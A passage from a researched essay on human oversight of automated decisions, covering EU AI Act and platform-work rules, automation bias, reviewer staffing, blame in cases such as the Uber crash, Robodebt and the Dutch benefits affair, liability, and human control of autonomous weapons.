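None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the package that would loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The Commission wanted technical standards to be ready first.

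### Stricter duties for work platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, is more demanding than the AI Act in several ways. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff for effective oversight, with the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal and disciplinary action for doing this job. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions together with workers' representatives.

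Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March because its software wrongly flagged a gap in her GPS signal as fraud. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and let her discuss them with a contact person. If she requests a review on 10 March, the platform must reply by 24 March, whereas the payroll applicant in Colorado might wait 90 days.

The deadline for correcting a mistake is less clear. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". Read literally, this gives the platform until 15 March, nine days before it has to answer her. National laws implementing the directive could clarify this.

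Few of those laws exist. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Germany had published no draft by late September, when the upper house of its parliament asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

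About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and most of them probably can't use these rights yet. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws. The directive bars governments from using it to justify lowering existing protection.

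### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In 2024, Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. The person needs causal power, meaning that she can change the outcome, and epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and reduce it. She also needs self-control, which she lacks if she is exhausted or drunk, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

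The EDPS describes several cases in which at least one of these conditions was missing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some lacked causal power in practice because local managers who feared scrutiny from above discouraged or prohibited overrides. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers often lacked epistemic access because they hadn't had enough training to interpret a risk score for partner violence.

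Content moderators often have seconds to judge violent or abusive material, and many get no psychological support, which must make it hard for them to keep their self-control. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the system. But managers set targets for the number of notices, so many employees processed notices without a proper review, aiming to meet the targets rather than serve the interests of the recipients.

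In its version of the list, the EDPS replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. The change draws attention to reviewers who are afraid to disagree, but agency overlaps with causal power and leaves out fatigue. It seems better to check for both fear and fatigue, since a reviewer can have either problem without the other.

The claim that these four conditions make oversight effective is partly true by definition. Someone who can recognise a risk, has the power to reduce it, is fit to act and wants to do so will usually reduce it. The list is therefore more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will work. It gives no measure of how much training is enough, for instance.

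### What counts as effective

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed a broader framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, after a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system. They judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a bank can't show that its oversight works by pointing to a signed form.

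The framework separates the people who do a task with AI from those who oversee it. In one example, a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. The emergency doctors who review the AI's flags are doing the task. A senior radiologist who audits their diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy are overseeing it. But Gaube and colleagues also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient as an overseer, so the distinction isn't sharp. The loan officer who both approves cases and checks the machine presents much the same difficulty.

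They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways a person can be effective. In a handover, she takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she finds wrong outputs while the system appears to be working normally. Synergy means she and the system together do better than either would alone. The loan officer who cut the error rate from 10% to 7.8% was detecting errors, but she achieved synergy only if she would have got more than 7.8% wrong by herself. Article 14 doesn't mention synergy, and Vaccaro's meta-analysis suggests that a law requiring it would be very hard to satisfy.

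Even a handover depends on the system detecting a case it can't handle. Organisations often assume that it will, and the EDPS includes this in its list of about a dozen wrong assumptions about oversight. A system that is wrong but has high confidence in its answer won't hand the case over. Welfare software could send a claim to a caseworker when the income records conflict, but only if its designers built in that check.

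Another assumption on the list is that reviewers can make up for a bad system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its provider relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many had too little time or didn't understand the system well enough to challenge it. The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that companies automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then give the operator what she called the impossible task of checking the machine.

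### What helps reviewers catch mistakes

If there is time, the reviewer can record her own decision before she sees the machine's. Some hospitals encourage radiologists to do this, and the EDPS says it can reduce automation bias. The recorded decisions also show the deployer how she reacts to the machine. Suppose a loan officer's first judgment differs from the machine's in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the machine is right in 70 of them. She was right in the other 30, so if she switches to the machine's answer in 95 cases, she gives up a correct judgment at least 25 times.

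Judging first can also make people too attached to their own view. That may be one reason the professionals in the European Commission's experiment, who had first written down what they wanted in an applicant, made so little use of the AI's advice. A bank that adopts this method should check for both kinds of mistake.

Training is the remedy closest to Article 14's clause on automation bias. A warning in the manual not to trust the system too much would be the easiest way to comply, but it would probably do little, since a similar warning seemed to make no difference in the Commission's experiment. According to the EDPS, research has found that people show less automation bias if they have seen the system fail during training. A bank could train its officers on last year's wrong refusals, but it should mix in correct ones, or the officers may only learn to be more suspicious in general.

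The evidence on explanations is mixed. In one study the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and their accuracy fell significantly when a system gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. But a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which the EDPS also cites, found that simple explanations could reduce overreliance on a system when tasks were difficult. Perhaps an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check and does harm when it only makes the answer sound reasonable. For example, a loan officer can check "refused because of a missed payment in 2024" more easily than "refused because of a weak credit profile".

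Reviewers also need protection when they override the machine, since some of them, perhaps including Kentucky's bail judges, follow it to avoid blame. The Platform Work Directive's ban on dismissing overseers removes the worst risk they face. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no protection as specific. Even with such a ban, an employer can discourage overrides by demanding a written justification only from people who disagree with the machine. Asking for a short reason either way would be fairer. The evidence for protection comes mostly from failures such as the Polish one, which show that pressure can defeat oversight but not how much a legal guarantee would improve it.

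The best way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention is to plant errors for them to catch. Airport security already does a version of this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they found them. The EDPS recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions.

Such tests are especially useful where reviewers rarely override the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. If the police had planted 200 wrong recommendations in fictional files and officers had caught 120, the catch rate would have been 60%, plus or minus about 7 percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points, so a small office would need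 to collect results over many months.

The catch rate is *d* in the earlier formula. A deployer also has to measure *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, like a misplaced decimal point, a high score is weak evidence that reviewers would notice a subtle bias.

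### How many reviewers this takes

Most of these remedies take time. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and wants a person to spend six minutes reviewing each one. That takes 1,000 hours a day, so the agency needs 125 reviewers working eight hours each. At 30 seconds per decision, it needs about ten. Neither figure allows for breaks, meetings or training. If reviewers spend six hours a day on cases, the agency needs 167 people for six-minute reviews and 14 for 30-second ones.

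If a reviewer costs €250 a day, the careful review costs about €3.10 per decision and the quick one about €0.26. The extra cost is justified if it prevents one more €500 mistake in every 175 decisions. But the agency pays the reviewers while the savings may go to claimants, so the agency has a reason to choose the quick review anyway.

An agency that can afford only ten reviewers could have them spend six minutes on each of 800 cases instead of 30 seconds on every case. Suppose that 5% of the machine's decisions are wrong, and that reviewers catch 10% of the errors with a quick look and 60% with a careful review, while overturning 1% of correct decisions either way. The agency might also be able to pick out 800 riskier cases, in which 15% of the decisions are wrong.

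| What ten reviewers do in a day | Wrong decisions they see | Corrected | Added | Effect on total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at all 10,000 for 30 seconds | 500 | 50 | 95 | 45 more |
| Review 800 random cases for six minutes | 40 | 24 | 8 | 16 fewer |
| Review 800 riskier cases for six minutes | 120 | 72 | 7 | 65 fewer |

On these invented but plausible figures, a quick look at every case is worse than no review. But sampling leaves the other 9,200 people without human review unless they ask for it. The EDPS warns that sampling may miss errors affecting particular groups, and that reviewers often check samples only after the decisions have taken effect. It suggests representative samples, with more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A platform can't use sampling for account suspensions, because the directive requires a human to make each of those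 decisions.

Reviewers seem to dislike checking everything. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three people, who had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. A sample of twelve people is too small to show which method catches the most errors, but reviewers who find their work pointless probably won't stay attentive for years.

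### Who is responsible for automation bias?

The AI Act mentions automation bias only in its rules for providers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer has much more control over workload, training, fatigue and accountability, which also affect how far people rely on a machine. For example, a software company can do very little if a bank gives its officer 300 files a day.

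Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. As a solution, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret these words in the light of Article 14. A deployer would then have to make its staff aware of automation bias to the extent that the deployer controls the causes. This reading is plausible, since an officer who doesn't know about the bias has hardly had the necessary training. The same words less clearly limit workload, although "support" could arguably include enough time.

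Enforcing either duty will be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, a single bad decision doesn't prove that the reviewer relied too much on the machine, and often nobody will know what the correct decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine the instructions and use time stamps to check how long each review took. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight.

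The focus on automation bias could also lead a provider to protect itself by designing an interface that constantly casts doubt on the system's output. Reviewers would then overturn more correct decisions, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would include algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. The postponement to 2027 leaves some time to add this.

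Better standards would still leave two gaps. Some providers exempt their systems from the high-risk rules by judging that the systems pose no significant risk, for example because they aren't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Nobody checks this judgment before the product goes on sale, and it may be wrong because of automation bias.

Providers may also know too little about their own products. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to study hiring software built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The firm that sells the software is responsible for complying with the Act, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then gets incomplete information too, and can't train its recruiters to look for weaknesses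 that its supplier doesn't know about.

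## Who is blamed when the human could not have stopped the machine?

An employer that knows little about its hiring software can still identify the recruiter who approved a rejection. If the rejection turns out to be unlawful, she is the easiest person to blame, even if nobody gave her the means to spot the problem. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

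One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. It came out later that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

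Elish also describes a case where the manufacturer was blamed instead of the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered nothing, so the technicians couldn't have known. These few cases suggest that operators are most exposed to blame when, in hindsight, they could have done something.

### The Uber crash

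On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

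The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake hard for no reason. The driver got no alert during that second, and an alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also kept the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off while its software was driving.

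Vasquez was looking down until about a second before impact, and she began to steer far too late. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone while she looked at a work messaging program, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 mph, the car covered about 20 metres a second. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 22 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 30 metres before braking. To stop in time, Vasquez therefore needed to notice Herzberg from a little over 50 metres away, about 2.6 seconds before impact. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have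 come too late, so she could have stopped in time only by watching the road.

She is therefore an imperfect example of someone who couldn't have stopped the machine. But Uber had made her failure much more likely. It had cut the second operator from each car in the autumn of 2017. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, yet it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked hers. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction like hers as a typical effect of automation complacency.

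After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, its updated software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

A prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The company settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years of supervised probation.

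The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, called Vasquez's inattention the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It seems fair that Vasquez had to answer for looking away. It is much harder to justify charging only her, when others had removed the second operator and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

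### Two benefits scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software that divided a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average didn't match what the person had reported, the software automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her average over the year is A$500 a fortnight, so the software counts A$500 as unreported income for each fortnight she claimed benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she gets a bill for A$3,250 that she doesn't owe.

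By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the royal commission's later finding that the department had done nothing to investigate discrepancies before it demanded explanations. Staff were under pressure to meet targets, so catching the machine's mistakes was mostly left to the recipients, who had to prove that they owed nothing.

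Senior officials had more information and more power. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had rejected income averaging in many cases. But the government kept relying on it until November 2019.

Counts of Robodebt's victims vary, partly because some include everyone who got a notice and others only people with unlawful debts. Information Age reports that 526,000 people got notices. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* says the government wrongly took A$721 million. A court approved a A$1.8 billion settlement in 2021. SBS News also reports links between the scheme and multiple suicides.

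The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department in 2015, during preparation of the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017.

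The NACC made no corruption findings against the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme was developed and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for criminal charges, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). The two corruption findings it did make concern misleading people who might have stopped the scheme. Institutional oversight, like a caseworker's review, can fail because the overseer has the wrong information.

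In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to pick out applications that seemed likely to contain mistakes or fraud. One of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores by hand, but couldn't see why the model had scored them so high, as Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

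The model caused harm, but so did a harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Under that reading, parents who had made a small mistake might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. An official who reviewed a file correctly and found a missing signature could therefore still ruin a family. In 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority advised it to compensate one group of parents, but her superiors didn't act on her advice.

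The government first estimated that the affair had harmed about 26,000 parents, but it has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, although its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority, which paid with public money.

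The main inquiries in the two countries did not end with a junior caseworker taking the blame. Elish's account may explain the difference from Tempe, since she expects moral crumple zones to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. In Tempe, the police released a video of a driver looking at her lap, whereas the benefits scandals emerged over years from hundreds of thousands of letters and decisions. Such gradual harm is less likely to produce a scapegoat, but it may also leave almost nobody personally accountable.

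### Naming the job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without specifying that person's role. They distinguish nine roles, and one person may have several. They also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for the machine's weaknesses and overlook the new problems that combining the two creates.

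| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | A caseworker accepts a claimant's excuse about a sick neighbour |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A bank employee halts a sudden wave of refusals |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A loan officer explains a refusal |
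| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | An official hears a claimant before stopping his rent money |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A doctor answers for a diagnosis |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An officer signs files she has no time to read |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each automated trade |
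| Warm body | Keep a job | A hospital keeps its radiologists whether or not they improve results |
| Interface | Connect the system to its users | A clerk helps a claimant with an online form |

A reviewer can succeed in one role and fail in another. If a loan officer raises the error rate from 2% to 3.2%, she has failed to correct errors, but she may still have given applicants a respectful hearing. A regulator can't tell whether a requirement has worked without knowing which role lawmakers intended the reviewer to play.

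A person in a corrective role can catch some of a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, at first often without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have had different cases, so review may not explain the whole gap.

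Crootof and colleagues say a person whose role is to be accountable may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The captain of the USS John McCain, a destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, lacked the information. He had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and his helmsmen missed a notice in tiny type about who was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then paid for a modified version of the same system on its other destroyers.

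Vasquez is a harder case. She could have braked in time if she had been watching, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly for long periods.

Requiring lawmakers to state the human overseer's job should help, since few would openly vote for a rule meant to give a company someone to blame. But stating the job isn't enough. Article 14 of the AI Act describes the overseer's tasks in some detail without guaranteeing her time to do them.

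### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to how companies and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing, in which firms make their products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase suggests safety without disclosing what the person does. Their argument relies partly on Green's finding that human review can legitimise flawed systems.

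They also think the loop metaphor is wrong. A remotely operated robot has a real control loop, in which its sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back to its motors. A system that decides on loans has no such return path. People who ask a colleague to "keep me in the loop" usually want information and don't expect to have to act. A company can use the phrase for someone who only receives information and let the public think she has control.

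The paper proposes a test that involves asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether there is evidence of it. If she has no evident effect, her role may be humanwashing. The test suits a company that advertises its reviewers as protection against errors. It may be too harsh on an operator who watches a reliable system for a year without having to intervene, or on someone whose job is to listen. The paper doesn't measure how common humanwashing is, but it proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out what the people "in the loop" do.

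### The case for a named person

Companies still have reasons to name the person responsible. Someone who knows she may have to defend a decision has a reason to take care over it. A prosecutor said of Vasquez that she "had one job and one job only", and a safety driver who expected no consequences would presumably be more tempted to pick up her phone. A court, or an inquiry into a military strike, can also question a named person about what she saw and what her managers told her. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out errors by designers and managers.

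The incentive works only if more care would make a difference. A loan officer with 90 seconds per file can't give herself more time, however much she fears a lawsuit. If she were personally liable, she might protect herself by always following the score.

Making the bank liable would work better here. Suppose a second officer costs €250 a day and would prevent five wrongful refusals a day, each costing the applicant €200. Hiring her would prevent €1,000 of harm a day, but the bank has a financial reason to hire her only if it must compensate the applicants.

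Some flaws are the provider's responsibility to fix. Suppose a mistake in the scoring model costs applicants at each of forty banks €50,000 a year, and correcting it costs €500,000. A bank liable for its own applicants' losses would not save enough in a year to pay for the correction, but a provider liable for the losses at all forty banks would save €2 million a year. If the provider had to pay for every mistake, however, the banks would have little reason to give their officers enough time to review decisions.

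Dividing liability according to who controlled the cause of the harm therefore makes sense, but an applicant can rarely find out who that was. It is probably best to make the deployer compensate her first, then let it recover money from the provider if the product was at fault. The reviewer would pay only for serious misconduct. A provider's contract could still undermine this arrangement by stopping the bank from recovering anything. *Humans Outside the Loop* identifies such contractual limits as an obstacle to holding AI companies liable, and proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

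In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

People whose cases had gone through a human reviewer probably lost less than this suggests. *Humanwashing* points out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to add a human in name only. Citizen groups had also complained that the proposal protected trade secrets and required claimants to prove too much.

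The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defect in a self-driving car's software kills a pedestrian, her family can claim against the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The directive covers injury and damage to property, but not the loss of a loan or a job. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank still has to rely on data protection, discrimination or national liability law.

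## Must a person decide when force is used?

Most remedies for a bad automated decision come afterwards. An applicant wrongly refused a loan can ask for a review, and a courier whose account was wrongly suspended can get it back. People who die in a mistaken strike can't appeal, so any protection has to work before the weapon hits. This is one reason the demand for a human decision is stronger in war than anywhere else.

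Another reason is moral. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that machines targeting people would cross a "moral red line". JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert's objection that such weapons reduce human life to data and algorithms. This objection would stand even if the machine never made a mistake, as would the benefit claimant's wish to be judged by someone who understands what losing a home is like.

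### What a person could control

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep real command over the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, but governments have never agreed on a definition.

Suppose an officer wants to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence vehicles in a valley, and she has armed drones that can recognise vehicles. She could control them in at least three ways:

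- She approves each target. A drone sends her a picture and doesn't fire until she confirms. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate. She needs time to look and a radio link that the enemy can't jam.
- She approves a class of targets in a bounded place and time, such as air-defence vehicles in this valley between two and three in the morning. The drones then pick the individual vehicles.
- She can abort. The drones choose their own targets and she can call them off, which makes her a switch. If she has four seconds to react, the switch is worth very little.

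The second method can protect civilians well if the officer chooses the limits carefully, although the first sounds the safest. Suppose the drones mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If 50 civilian vehicles are in the valley at night, the drones would attack one of them in about one mission out of 20. Over a city with 5,000 civilian vehicles on the road, they would attack an average of five per mission. The drones are equally accurate in both places, so the difference comes from the officer's decision about where and when to use them.

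That decision is only as good as her prediction of what the drones will do. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike. The ICRC therefore wants to ban weapons whose effects the operator can't predict. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, the ICRC also wants to ban weapons that target people and to require human control over the rest.

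Under these rules, the officer could perhaps send her drones after vehicles but not soldiers, however accurate the drones were. One argument for the distinction is that a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded stops being a lawful target, and recognising this can take a lot of judgment. The distinction isn't completely clear-cut, though, because the crews of air-defence vehicles may also want to surrender.

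### The American standard

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

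The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. An officer can exercise judgment in advance, so all three of the arrangements above could satisfy it. The directive mostly adds procedure. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack don't need the review. A weapon must also operate within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input.

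In the valley, this may be much the same as meaningful human control. The larger difference is who decides whether the control is sufficient. A treaty would let other governments object, whereas the Pentagon interprets its own directive and can rewrite it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. The directive's word "appropriate" is so flexible that it does little to stop such priorities from reducing the human role.

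### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of the year.

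Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding measures, as Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports.

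Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. But it doesn't specify how much an officer must know before releasing a weapon that chooses its own targets. A treaty could specify that, or at least ban the worst cases.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it no longer specified a treaty but still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".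 By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

An expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the text, after which governments will decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but says the objections on the last night came mostly from Russia. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition. The United States seems to have objected more at earlier stages, when it and Russia gradually weakened the text.

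Either country can still veto a binding text in 2028, so Løvold thinks serious supporters will have to pursue one outside the convention. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also start without the countries whose weapons matter most, but it could still make those weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

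### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a severe test of human control that exists on paper. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. O'Connor puts the number of targets struck at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

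On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have spent longer on each. Twenty-one teams working around the clock could have given every target half an hour, and the military could have examined fixed sites before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

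In Minab, at least, the mistake began long before the war. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the intelligence systems weren't connected. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. A fair amount of information about the school was also public, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

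American officials have given several accounts of the cause, nearly all of them anonymously:

- In March a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.
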